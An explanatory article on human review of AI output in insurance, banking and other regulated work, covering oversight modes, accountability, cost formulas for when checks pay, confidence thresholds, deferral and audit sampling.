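# Human Judgement and Reviewer Accountability in AI-Assisted Work

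## What a human co-pilot is, and what it means to be answerable

Human review of AI output means having a person check what an AI system drafts, recommends or does, and making that person answer for the result. Insurers, banks, hospitals, accountants and law firms use it because a mistake in their work can seriously harm a customer or break the law. Many of the AI systems they review are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to write drafts and answer questions. Others are agents, programs often built on language models that carry out a chain of steps, such as searching files, sending messages and moving money, without an instruction for each one. Usually one organisation, the provider, builds or supplies the system, and another, the deployer, uses it in its own work.

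Firms hope a human co-pilot will catch the AI system's mistakes. The co-pilot also gives customers, managers and courts someone to hold accountable, even when he or she catches nothing.

The common name, "human in the loop", covers both hopes without distinguishing them. Axios (2025) observed in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* that technology executives kept promising humans in the loop, though nobody had settled who they were or what the loop was. Some of the vagueness comes from the phrase's history in three fields, which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. In aviation, the human was there to prevent unintended harm; in the debate over autonomous weapons, to authorise consequential actions; and in machine learning, to supply responses that engineers could use for further training. A clerk who approves an AI-drafted letter may be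 doing all three at once, though supplying training data doesn't affect whether that letter is right.

### Who sits in which seat

The word "co-pilot" can be confusing because, in products that carry the name, the AI system assists and the person is the pilot. Allianz, the German insurer, launched its Insurance Copilot in 2024 for car claims in Austria. The software summarises the claim and the contract, compares invoices with the description of the incident, highlights discrepancies and suggests a next step. A claims handler then verifies the information and makes the final decision on cover and payment. In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, Sellen and Horvitz explain that the metaphor implies a pilot who makes the critical decisions, hands duties to the co-pilot and takes them back, and understands the flight more fully than the co-pilot needs to. They add that keeping a person in charge does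 not always give better results, since machines do some predictive and diagnostic tasks more accurately, but it does make clear who is answerable.

A "human co-pilot" is a person who checks work done by an AI system. Spera (2025) describes this as a reversal of the usual model, with AI systems as the primary operators. Bowie's *AI assistants for human overseers?* (2026) presents financial firms with the same choice, and its headline gives the alternative as human checks and balances for AI actors. The reversal matters because accountability does not move to the AI system along with the work. A human co-pilot may see less of the case than the system did, and see it later, but the firm still expects them to answer for the result, as an airline expects of a captain.

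A human co-pilot, or more plainly a reviewer, checks an AI system's output and can accept, change or reject it. An override is a reviewer's decision to change, reject or stop what the system proposed. Sign-off is the reviewer's recorded act of releasing an output and taking on a stated responsibility for it.

### Approving, watching and setting limits

Reviewers work under three broad arrangements. Under approval, nothing takes effect until a person releases it, as with the Allianz handler and the payout. Under monitoring, the system acts on its own while a person watches and steps in when needed. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, give the example of software that processes reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials. It completes most cases alone and flags the rest for a person, such as those where the effect may have been serious after all. Under limit-setting,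 a person decides beforehand what the system may do, and it runs within those limits. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for giving agents verifiable identities, describes an owner, Alice, who permits her agent to trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which the permission lapses.

Different writers use the labels for these arrangements (human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command) in different ways. Kandikatla and Radeljić illustrate human-in-command with a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's predictions of safety risks in a trial, which looks very much like approval. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use the same label for people who determine how a system functions at a high level. Clients who are promised a "human in command" therefore learn little unless the firm specifies what that person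 does and when.

Monitoring a system is in some ways harder than doing the task oneself. In March 2018, a test car that Uber was running in self-driving mode struck and killed a pedestrian. The operator was supposed to keep hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake without touching either, since touching them would switch the system off. Chiodo and colleagues, drawing on the accident investigators' report, recount that the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and that the operator was looking down for the last six seconds. The system first warned of the impact 0.2 seconds beforehand, roughly the time a person takes to react. An attentive operator might have prevented the death, but only by acting before the warning.

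Software firms have nonetheless been moving away from approving each small output. A 2026 Microsoft article for managers describes four patterns that developers passed through in about four years, each with more work for one person to sign off. The author writes code while the AI system suggests the next line. The editor judges a complete draft of a feature. The director hands over a whole task with a specification and evaluates the finished product. The orchestrator runs several agents against a backlog of tasks and sees mainly the exceptions. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes a similar shift from doing work to supervising it in design, writing and other knowledge work. Microsoft sells tools for this way of working, yet it concludes that accountability "doesn't scale with delegation". A developer with ten agents has ten times the output to answer for and the same number of hours,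 so the firm has to build checks and dashboards to compensate.

### How much the person's input can change

One can also sort these systems by asking how far the person's input is able to alter the result. Chiodo and colleagues do this with a device from the theory of computation, the oracle machine. This is a program that can pause at certain points, pass a question to an outside source (the oracle) and carry on with the answer. In their model the AI system and its workflow are the program, and the person is the oracle. A question is "real" only if the program could still produce more than one output, depending on the answer. The person may also stop the program so that it produces nothing, but that power does not make a question real. The result is a scale with three classes:

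- **Trivial monitoring.** The program contains no real questions. The person can halt it or let it finish, and if it finishes, the output is the same whoever was watching.
- **Endpoint action.** There is exactly one real question, it comes last, and the person's answer is the output. In computability theory this is a many-one reduction.
- **Involved interaction.** There is more than one real question, possibly with no limit fixed in advance, and each answer affects what the program does next. This corresponds to a Turing reduction.

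Their example is a route planner. If the driver enters a start and a destination and can only take or ignore the one route offered, the driver is a trivial monitor. If the planner offers the fastest, the most fuel-efficient and the most reliable routes, and the driver picks one, that is an endpoint action. In an involved interaction, the driver types "I want to visit my sibling", answers questions about dates, luggage and travelling companions, and may end up with a suggestion to take the train.

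Asking a person more questions does not necessarily involve them more. Twenty yes-or-no questions, all fixed in advance, are computationally almost the same as a single question at the end with 2²⁰ (1,048,576) options, though Chiodo and colleagues concede that no person could choose sensibly from such a list. The formal test also does not require questions to be worthwhile, so a system that stops to ask a person for the sum of one and one would pass. The classes measure how much room a design leaves for human influence, not what people do with it.

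In office work, the scheme's categories don't line up with approval, monitoring and limit-setting. A claims handler who can only release or block a drafted letter is a trivial monitor, however carefully she reads. If she can also correct the amount, her work becomes an endpoint action. On a strict reading, Alice is not in the loop if she cannot reach her agent while it trades, although her $50,000 limit may well have shaped the outcome more than any handler's correction would. The Uber car also fits the scheme awkwardly. Chiodo and colleagues call it trivial monitoring, but an operator who brakes or steers does more than halt a calculation.

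They favour involved interaction because someone who takes part throughout has more chances to notice a fault and to supply knowledge that the system lacks. They argue this from design and offer no measurements of how many errors people catch in each class. They also see a drawback that they consider unavoidable. The more often person and machine shape each other's next step, the harder it becomes to work out afterwards whose contribution produced a mistake, even with a full log. "Unavoidable" may be too strong, since an investigator with a log can often rerun the program with one answer changed. But the log doesn't show how the person would have replied to the different question that came next, so some of the difficulty remains. Blame is much easier to assign when a person acts only at the end, but it may still be unfair.

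### Doing, deciding, answering and being liable

"Responsible" can mean at least four things here: doing the task, having authority over it, answering for it, and being legally liable for it. A sole trader who works without help is responsible in all four senses, and everyday speech seldom needs to separate them, but the distinctions matter in AI-assisted work. Suppose an AI system drafts a refusal of a valid insurance claim, and a handler with authority over claims of that size releases it. The system did most of the task. The handler had the authority and will have to explain the decision to a manager, but the insurer is legally liable to the policyholder for the money.

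Authority is the power to settle how the work proceeds and whether its result takes effect. It can pass to a machine without anyone quite deciding that it should. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that people who give an agent a loosely worded instruction also give it considerable authority over how to carry out the task. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) treat delegation as assigning authority and responsibility as well as dividing up work. For this reason, the identity scheme in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* records delegation separately from ownership. The delegation record sets out what the agent may do and the date its permission expires, and the ownership record ties the agent to the human who answers for it.

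Being answerable for a task means having to explain the work and bear the consequences, such as a reprimand or a lost job. A 1979 IBM training manual, quoted in Bonderud's *AI decision-making* (2025), stated that "a computer can never be held accountable" and concluded that it must never make a management decision. Many firms accept that a computer can't be held accountable, but they let it make or all but make the decision and hold an employee accountable instead. According to Accounting Today's *AI in accounting*, all professionals at the accountancy firm KPMG are responsible for what they produce with their AI assistants, and a person must review any output that the business uses. The Trusted Professional reported in 2024 that RSM, another accountancy firm, has a written policy that every deliverable is the product of the individuals who create it.

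One good reason to name individuals is that shared accountability often ends as no accountability, as Guy Pearce, a consultant whom Bonderud interviewed, warns. But naming someone does not give that person authority. *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships* (2026) calls an organisation a "Minotaur" when an AI system sets the operative logic while people keep a formal override or carry the accountability. In one of its examples, compliance software largely determines which cases anyone investigates, so the chief risk officer answers for choices that he or she mostly never sees. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, argues that a reviewer needs to be well informed and also to have permission and practical power to act on an independent judgement in the time available. Without these, the reviewer risks becoming what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple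 zone, someone who takes the blame for a system that he or she could not really control.

Few large companies had settled this by mid-2025. Capgemini Research Institute's *Harnessing the value of AI* (2025) found that, of 974 organisations using AI agents or planning to, fewer than one in five had updated job roles and responsibilities to account for them.

Legal liability is what a court or regulator can impose, such as damages, a fine or a criminal penalty. It often falls on the organisation, but after the Uber crash the criminal case was against the operator, not the company.

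### Regulated and sensitive uses

A use of AI is regulated when a law or a licence governs the decision, as in insurance claims handling. In January 2026 the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, began a nine-state pilot of a tool for assessing how insurers govern their AI systems, according to a sponsored article in Claims Journal (2026). In licensed professions, the duty falls on a person. Alex Smith of the legal software company iManage told the Law Gazette that technologists tend to forget that somebody with a professional qualification is responsible for the output of any legal work.

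A use is sensitive when an error or a leak does serious harm. Tomašev and colleagues list properties of a task that help make "serious" more precise. Criticality is how severe the consequences of failure are. Reversibility is how far someone can undo the effects, which is lower for sending an email than for drafting one. They also include how much confidential context the task requires, because each extra document a system reads is one more it can expose.

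Many uses are both regulated and sensitive, but some are only one of the two. A small windscreen claim is regulated although the stakes are low, and a memo about an unannounced merger is sensitive even if drafting it requires no licence. The stakes also depend on whose harm is counted. Pearce calls AI lending decisions relatively low in stakes because the worst outcome he considers is a borrower defaulting, which harms the lender. But an applicant whom the system wrongly turns down may lose a home, and the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, classifies the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk.

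### An insurer with invented figures

Imagine an insurer whose AI system drafts 1,000 claim decisions a day, of which 40 are wrong. A careful check takes a handler 10 minutes and costs 8 euros, whether the draft is right or wrong. An escaped error, meaning a wrong decision that passes review and takes effect, costs 300 euros on average. All these figures are invented. The 300 euros covers only the insurer's loss and excludes the loss to a customer who accepts a wrongful refusal without complaint.

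With no review, the errors cost 40 × 300 = 12,000 euros a day. Checking every draft costs 1,000 × 8 = 8,000 euros and takes 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours, which is an eight-hour day for 21 people. They would read 24 correct drafts for every wrong one. If they caught all 40 errors, the insurer would be 4,000 euros a day better off than with no review. Each miss would reduce that gain by 300 euros, so with 14 misses the review would cost more than it saves. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch, and 14 misses in 40 gives a *d* of 65 per cent. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence that it is wrong, can lower *d*.

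## Deciding which tasks and which cases a person keeps

The insurer in that example could only check every draft or none. Real firms can also keep some tasks away from the AI system altogether, and within a task they can send some cases to a person and let the rest through.

### Rating the tasks in a job

To settle an insurance claim, someone has to read the invoices, check the policy, estimate the damage, look for signs of fraud, decide whether to pay and write to the customer. An AI system may do some of these tasks well and others badly, so the question of whether AI can handle claims is too broad to be useful.

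A firm can instead rate each task on five factors: the harm an error would do, whether anyone could undo it, how easily a person can check the output, how accurate the AI system is, and what the law allows. It then assigns the task one of four modes. In "AI alone", the output takes effect without anyone looking at the case. In "AI and review", a reviewer checks the output before it takes effect. In "person with AI help", a person does the work and consults the system along the way. In "person alone", the person doesn't use the system. The table applies this method to a home insurer, with invented ratings.

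| Task | Harm from an error | Can anyone undo it? | Easy to check? | AI accuracy | Legal limits | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy figures from an invoice | Low | Yes | Yes | High | Few | AI alone |
| Draft a decision on a routine claim | Medium | Usually | Fairly | High | Some | AI with review |
| Estimate structural damage | High | Partly | No | Medium | Few | Person with AI help |
| Accuse a customer of fraud | Very high | Hardly | No | Low | Many | Person alone |

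Ease of checking has its own column because it determines whether reviewing the AI's output takes less work than doing the task. Comparing a copied total with an invoice takes seconds, but judging whether a crack came from subsidence may require a visit to the house. A handler who makes that visit might as well write the estimate.

A legal limit can settle the mode regardless of the other ratings. In 2025 four US states passed bills to stop health insurers from using AI to deny requests on grounds of medical necessity or to refuse prior authorisation, according to KLRD's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), a briefing for Kansas legislators. The bans concern denials, so the same system could apparently still approve requests alone. The European Union's guidance is more general. Its insurance supervisor, EIOPA, calls for governance in proportion to risk in its *Opinion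 on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025). According to the law firm William Fry, insurers are to start by assessing each system on criteria such as the scale of its data processing and the sensitivity of the data.

The list of factors is longer for agents, because they act as well as write. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates factors that make an error worse from factors that make it more likely. An error is worse if the agent can change records rather than only read them, and more likely if the agent can choose its own steps. Access to outside systems affects both severity and likelihood, because an agent that can send data out can leak it, and one that reads the open web may come across text planted there to misdirect it.

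### Matching the AI system's role to the task

Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, offer a more compact scheme. They grade a task's risk as low, intermediate or high and its complexity as low, moderate or high, then use both grades to choose one of three roles for the AI system. An autonomous system does the whole task, such as approving routine requests for time off. An assistive system shares a task, such as inspecting a bridge or drafting a document, with a person who keeps the decisions. An adversarial system challenges a person's judgement on a task that is both risky and complex, such as a difficult medical diagnosis.

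In the adversarial role, the person decides first and the system then looks for mistakes, which reverses the usual order. For a disputed liability claim, an insurer could have the handler reach a view and then have the system argue the other side. The handler would then have thought the claim through before seeing any machine-written answer.

Routine but dangerous work fits the three roles less well. For dispensing medicines, Afroogh and colleagues want partial automation under strict human oversight. They draw this as a fourth zone on their chart but don't give it a role of its own, although it is close to what most firms mean by a human in the loop. They also write that complete human autonomy without AI is never justified, which contradicts their recommendation to avoid AI for patients at intermediate risk whose condition is most uncertain. They base the scheme on argument and other people's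 experiments, and leave testing it to future work. The scheme also counts the preferences of the people affected, which a purely financial rating would miss. For example, a patient may want to hear a diagnosis from a doctor even if a machine is just as accurate.

### How three firms divide the work

Dayos, a business automation company in Singapore, built an agent to handle its own IT requests. According to IMDA's published account, the firm scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, go to the agent alone. It proposes a fix and adjusts it until the employee who asked is satisfied. For another 30 per cent, such as corrections to the chart of accounts, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the repair. The agent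 does not handle the last 10 per cent, which includes security changes.

This is much like the task rating described above, but it leaves out legal limits. Its weak point is the wording of the categories. The published table puts "access requests" in the automated tier and "permission modifications" in the forbidden one, although granting access usually means modifying a permission. Someone at Dayos has to define these categories more precisely than the table does.

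Bank of Singapore, the private bank of OCBC, uses AI agents to draft memos on where a client's wealth came from. The agents extract figures from tax returns and company reports, write the draft and check it. People review the work at several points, including right after the agents assess the income documents, and give the final approval. Reviewing midway helps because a misread salary could otherwise affect every later paragraph.

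Allianz has chosen different modes for two kinds of simple claim. In Germany, it processed 49.7 per cent of pet insurance claims fully automatically in 2025 and sent cases to people when the system was uncertain, according to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes how seven AI agents in Australia prepare claims of under 500 Australian dollars for food that spoiled in a power cut. The agents check the cover, the weather and signs of fraud, but a person makes every payment decision. Both tasks would probably fall in the same row of the table if rated for harm and reversibility, so the difference may come from local law, the age of the systems or managers' caution.

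Any such rating also goes out of date. *The Model Mastery Lifecycle* (Chignell, Chung and colleagues, 2024), a framework with two co-authors from the insurer Sun Life, describes four stages as a model improves at a task. The model starts out clearly worse than people, becomes a useful partner, enters a "zone of uncertainty" where nobody is sure how to divide the work, and finally outperforms the experts. Chignell and colleagues warn that experts may be slow to recognise the last stage, while inexperienced users may assume a model has reached it before it has. A firm can guard against both mistakes by re-rating tasks at fixed intervals, using measured error rates.

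### What each mode costs

Ratings of "high" and "medium" don't show how much a firm should pay for a check. Suppose a handler at the invented insurer, working without AI, spends 25 euros' worth of time on each claim and gets 3 per cent of claims wrong. The AI system costs 0.50 euros a draft and gets 4 per cent wrong, as before. A reviewer costs 8 euros a draft and catches 70 per cent of the errors. The expected cost per claim of a mode is the cost of the work plus the chance of an uncaught error multiplied by the cost of that error.

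| Mode | Sum for a 300-euro error | Expected cost | If an error costs 3,000 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 25 + 0.03 × 300 | 34.00 | 115.00 |
| AI alone | 0.5 + 0.04 × 300 | 12.50 | 120.50 |
| AI with review | 0.5 + 8 + 0.04 × 0.3 × 300 | 12.10 | 44.50 |

For small errors, review costs only 40 cents less per claim than AI alone, because a detection rate of 70 per cent is barely above the break-even point. For large errors, AI alone is the most expensive of the three options, and review costs 76 euros less per claim. A handler working alone is never the cheapest option, because 3 per cent of handlers' own decisions are wrong, compared with only 1.2 per cent of reviewed drafts. That could change only if reviewers caught less than a quarter of the errors.

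These sums are incomplete. A claimant may have a legal right to a human decision, and saving 20 euros doesn't remove that right. The sums also leave out what a customer loses when a claim is wrongly refused, so a firm that minimised its own costs would check refusals too little. One fault in an AI system can spoil hundreds of claims in an afternoon, while handlers' mistakes tend to be scattered, and averages don't show this difference. After a few years, a firm whose handlers only review may have none who can settle a difficult claim unaided.

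The table has no row for a person with AI help, because the other figures don't determine that mode's error rate. The row for review assumes that reviewers remove errors and never add any, but experiments on people working with AI give some reason to doubt that.

### Whether the pair beats the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The paper compared them using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

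The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI system performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI system did, adding a person made the results worse (g = −0.54). One team found both patterns with the same set-up. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI system was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the pair 69 per cent. In identifying birds, the AI system scored 73 per cent, people 81 per cent and the pair 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI system, though they can't prove it from their data.

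The type of task mattered too. Combinations showed performance losses when people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), as a handler does when approving or refusing a claim. They seemed to show gains when people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), but that figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, so the 2024 study is now partly out of date. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) followed it up in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read experiments with generative AI and pooling 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI system alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). The study covers only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear,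 so many of the models in it are probably weaker than those that firms use now. If stronger AI widens the gap between machine and reviewer, the 2024 pattern suggests that the loss from adding a reviewer would grow.

Other work is more encouraging. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 2024 data and found signs that people did better when they received explanations and also learned afterwards whether they had been right. People can sometimes improve results even when the model is better on its own. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 71 per cent alone and beat the average person, but people working with it did better still. Their answers weren't consistent with simply copying the model.

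For a firm that is not allowed to automate a decision fully, the relevant comparison is between people working with AI and people working alone, and it favours using AI. For a firm that is free to choose, the most practical finding in *AutoAnalysis* is that pairs did better when person and machine handled different parts of the work. This is a correlation across experiments that differed in many other ways, and only three experiments in the 2024 study had tried such a fixed division. Still, it fits Vaccaro's suggestion to TechTarget's *Humans and AI* that a system reading medical images should handle the cases where its confidence is high and pass the uncertain ones to a person, instead of giving a recommendation on every image for someone to second-guess.

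### When a check pays for itself

To divide cases in this way, a firm needs to know when a check is worth its price. Let p be the chance that a particular draft is wrong, C the cost of an escaped error and c the cost of a check. Without review, the expected loss is p × C. With review, the firm pays c and the error still escapes with probability p × (1 − d), where d is the detection rate. Review is therefore cheaper when

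c + p × (1 − d) × C < p × C,

which simplifies to

p × d × C > c.

If a check costs 8 euros, a missed error costs 300 and reviewers catch 70 per cent of errors, a draft is worth checking when p, the probability that it contains an error, is above 8 ÷ (0.7 × 300), or 3.8 per cent. If reviewers catch only 40 per cent of errors, the threshold rises to 6.7 per cent. Less effective reviewers should therefore see fewer drafts, because more of their checks are wasted. A manager who learns that reviewers are missing errors may well want to order more checking instead.

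The insurer's average draft has a 4 per cent chance of being wrong, only just above the threshold, so checking everything saved little. The insurer can save more by checking only the drafts most likely to be wrong. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 daily drafts, perhaps those with handwritten invoices, are wrong 15 per cent of the time and the other 800 are wrong 1.25 per cent of the time, which still makes 40 errors. Leaving aside the small cost of the AI system, no review costs 12,000 euros a day and checking everything costs 11,600. Checking only the 200 costs 1,600 euros in handlers' time and lets 19 errors through, for a total of 7,300 euros. It also takes about four people instead of 21.

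*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives an equivalent rule for software that reads the fields of a financial document. It recommends review when a field's chance of being correct is below 1 − r − c/C, where r is the chance that an error remains after review. Replacing r with p × (1 − d) gives the rule above. A single threshold for every field is therefore generally wasteful. A wrong account number can send a payment to a stranger, so account numbers warrant review at a much lower level of doubt than street names.

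A check also delays more work at some times of day than at others. *Queue & AI* (2026) models an office where each minute spent on one draft delays all the work behind it. As the queue grows, the threshold for review rises and more drafts go through unchecked. An insurer that sets its threshold in a quiet week should therefore expect handlers not to keep to it after a storm, and may want to decide in advance which checks they must never skip.

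When there is time to check only some drafts, the ones most worth checking are those where review is expected to save the most, which aren't always those most likely to be wrong. A draft with a 20 per cent chance of an error that handlers rarely spot (d = 0.1) offers an expected saving of 0.2 × 0.1 × 300 = 6 euros, while one with a 10 per cent chance of an obvious error (d = 0.8) offers 24 euros. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) compared ranking by risk of error with ranking by the value of review on a benchmark of AI answers. With time to check 20 per cent of the answers, the two rankings performed almost equally on one measure of exposure to wrong answers. Ranking by the value of review did better on a second measure, but that advantage depended on assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can fix.

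### Reviewers who spoil correct drafts

In the hotel-review experiment, the pair scored four points below the machine, so people must have rejected more good answers than bad ones. The rule needs a term for this. Let w be the chance that a reviewer wrongly overrides a correct draft, and suppose that such an override costs as much as any other error. Review then pays when

p × d × C > c + (1 − p) × w × C.

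Even a small w matters because reviewers see so many correct drafts. If w is 1 per cent, handlers who check all 1,000 drafts introduce about ten new errors a day. Those errors cost 2,880 euros, far more than the 400 euros that full review would otherwise save. The threshold for p rises from 3.8 to 5.2 per cent. Checking only the 200 riskier drafts is still well worth it.

Wrongful overrides matter more when the stakes are high. When an error costs 3,000 euros, the simple rule puts the threshold at 0.38 per cent, which seems to justify checking nearly everything. Setting w at 1 per cent raises the threshold to 1.8 per cent. Even if checks cost nothing, it would still be 1.4 per cent, because a reviewer would do more harm than good on drafts with a lower risk of error. Checking more of those drafts makes sense only if the reviewer has better evidence than the same file, such as a call to the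 customer.

### When the machine should hand over

Engineers studied this problem long before language models. In 1970, C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that recognise printed characters, published the classic solution. The machine estimates the probability of each possible answer. It gives the most likely answer if that answer's probability reaches a cut-off, and otherwise "rejects" the case and leaves it to someone else. If correct answers carry no penalty, the best cut-off is 1 minus the ratio of the penalty for a rejection to the penalty for an error. Chow proved that, if the probabilities are right, no other rule makes fewer errors for the same number of rejections.

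*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the same kind of cut-off for AI agents that can either act or ask a person. With the insurer's figures, the cut-off is 1 − 8/300, so the agent should ask whenever it is less than 97.3 per cent sure. That means asking when the chance of error is above 2.7 per cent. This threshold is lower than the 3.8 per cent calculated earlier because the formula assumes that the person who takes over is always right.

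Learning to defer, a method that Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced in 2018, drops that assumption. Engineers train the system on past cases that include both people's decisions and the correct answers. The system learns to hand over the cases where a person is likely to do better, which are not always the ones where its own confidence is low. Suppose the AI system is right on 85 per cent of theft claims and handlers on 97 per cent, while on water damage the figures are 90 and 88. A fresh decision by a handler costs 25 euros. Under Chow's rule both kinds of claim go to a handler, because the system's confidence is below 1 − 25/300, or about 92 per cent. A system that has learned to defer sends only the theft claims, because the handler's extra 12 points of accuracy there are worth 36 euros per claim, more than the decision costs, while on water damage the handler is slightly less accurate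 than the system.

The drawback is that a firm needs records of people deciding the same kinds of case, and a reliable way to tell who was right. Those records become outdated as handlers leave or improve. Once the system is deciding the water-damage claims, there are no new human decisions to compare it with.

Some firms use a simpler rule that needs no probabilities. For food-spoilage claims in Australia, Allianz sends every potential rejection to an experienced claims handler. This rule routes cases by who would bear the error, since a wrong refusal harms the customer and a wrong payment costs the insurer a few hundred dollars. IMDA suggests similar fixed triggers for agents, such as any payment, any permanent deletion, or a delivery route twice as long as the median. These rules catch some cases in which the system is confidently wrong, which a confidence threshold would miss.

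### Why a confidence score can mislead

All the formulas require a value for p, and nobody knows it for a single draft. Firms estimate it by asking the model how sure it is, by reading the probabilities it assigns to the next token (a word or fragment of a word), or by training a second model to predict when the first is wrong. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) uses a second model for content moderation and sets its threshold from the costs of missed errors and of reviewers' time, including the time they waste on correct outputs. Jesse McCrosky, a consultant whom TechTarget interviewed, built a confidence model for a client that processed bank and tax statements, so that people could handle the doubtful statements.

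Scores are calibrated if, for example, about 95 in 100 of the drafts scored at 95 per cent are correct. If the insurer's system is overconfident by five points, a draft with a 92 per cent chance of being correct scores 97 and skips review, although its 8 per cent chance of error is twice the threshold. An underconfident system wastes reviewers' time, and *Act or Escalate?* proves that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction.

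Calibration on small units doesn't carry over to large ones either. If a system reads each of 20 fields on a form correctly 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole form right only 82 per cent of the time. A firm that pays out on whole forms therefore needs a score calibrated on whole forms.

*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) shows how much can depend on details that a manager would never see. The experiment used GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, and compared the results with labels from human coders. It tested eight versions of the set-up, which differed in choices any office might make, such as whether the prompt contained examples or asked the model to reason first. All eight were almost equally accurate, at between 68.2 and 70.3 per cent. Yorke then applied the same rule to each version, sending an answer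 to review if its score was below 0.99. The score was the highest probability the model gave to any valid topic code at a chosen point in its output.

The rule flagged 41.0 per cent of answers in one version and 0.9 per cent in another. In the standard version it flagged 36.0 per cent, and the answers it let through were 83.6 per cent accurate, against 69.6 per cent for all answers. The score was useful but far from calibrated, since about one in six answers with a score of at least 0.99 disagreed with the human coders. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, nearly every score was close to 1, whether the answer was right or wrong, so the rule was almost useless.

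Yorke gives a likely technical reason. If the reasoning comes first, the program may read the score from a token before the final answer. So the experiment doesn't prove that reasoning makes models overconfident. It also used one older model on one task, and nobody reviewed the flagged answers. But the fault would be easy to miss in an office, where a dashboard would show a short review queue and a threshold that seemed to work.

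Asking the model several times and trusting the answers that agree is only a partial remedy. For 191 of the questions, all eight versions gave the same label, but the human coders had chosen a different one. Some of those may be the coders' mistakes, since many questions touch on more than one topic. Still, the eight versions come from the same model, so their answers are not independent.

### Sampling the drafts that nobody checked

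If handlers see only flagged drafts, they can't tell how many errors the rest contain. Complaints won't reveal this either, because customers rarely object to being overpaid and may not know when a refusal is wrong. The firm therefore needs to check a random sample of the unflagged drafts.

If the firm checks 300 random drafts and finds no errors, it can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true error rate is below about 1 per cent. This is because, at an error rate of p, the chance of finding no errors in 300 drafts is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is 0.99 per cent. When n cases contain no errors, statisticians approximate this upper limit as 3 divided by n, which they call the "rule of three".

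For the insurer, 1 per cent is well below the 3.8 per cent threshold, so a clean sample would justify leaving those drafts unchecked. At 8 euros each, 300 checks cost 2,400 euros, or 240 a day if spread over two working weeks. When an error costs 3,000 euros, the threshold falls to 0.38 per cent and the firm needs nearly 800 clean drafts. Most samples will contain some errors, about four in 300 on average at the 1.25 per cent error rate assumed earlier. A single error raises the upper limit to about 1.6 per cent, which the insurer can still accept for small claims.

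The upper limit on the error rate assumes that the auditor finds every error in the sample. If the auditor catches only 70 per cent of them, a limit of 1 per cent becomes about 1.4 per cent, so an audit deserves more time per case than an ordinary review. The sample must also be random within each group that matters. Three hundred drafts with no errors would give little evidence about refusals if nearly all of them were approvals.

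Dayos has a designated reviewer audit a cross-section of its automated requests every two weeks, though the published account gives neither the sample size nor the number of errors found. Allianz uses dashboards that compare its Australian system's outputs with actual claim outcomes. Either method can also supply the fresh human decisions that a system needs to keep learning when to defer. The count has to start again whenever the system changes, and a firm may not notice the change. Yorke's repeat runs called the model by a general name rather than a dated version, and a provider can switch such a name to a newer model without the customer changing anything.

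## Why reviewers miss errors in AI output

The insurer assumed in its calculations that reviewers catch 70 per cent of wrong drafts, but people in experiments often catch far fewer. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average the doctors caught about 33 per cent of these, and only one doctor corrected all four. According to Epocrates, the doctors submitted 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited. In a survey, 90 per cent of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

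Telling reviewers to be more careful, as a manager who sees such figures may well do, helps only if carelessness is the main cause. Research on aviation, industrial plants and medicine points to several other causes.

### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Automation bias leads people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to fail to act because the system gave no warning. A claims handler may refuse a valid claim after reading in the draft that the policy has lapsed, or pay a fraudulent one because no fraud alert appeared. Researchers first described the tendency in aviation and later found it in medicine, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of clinical studies.

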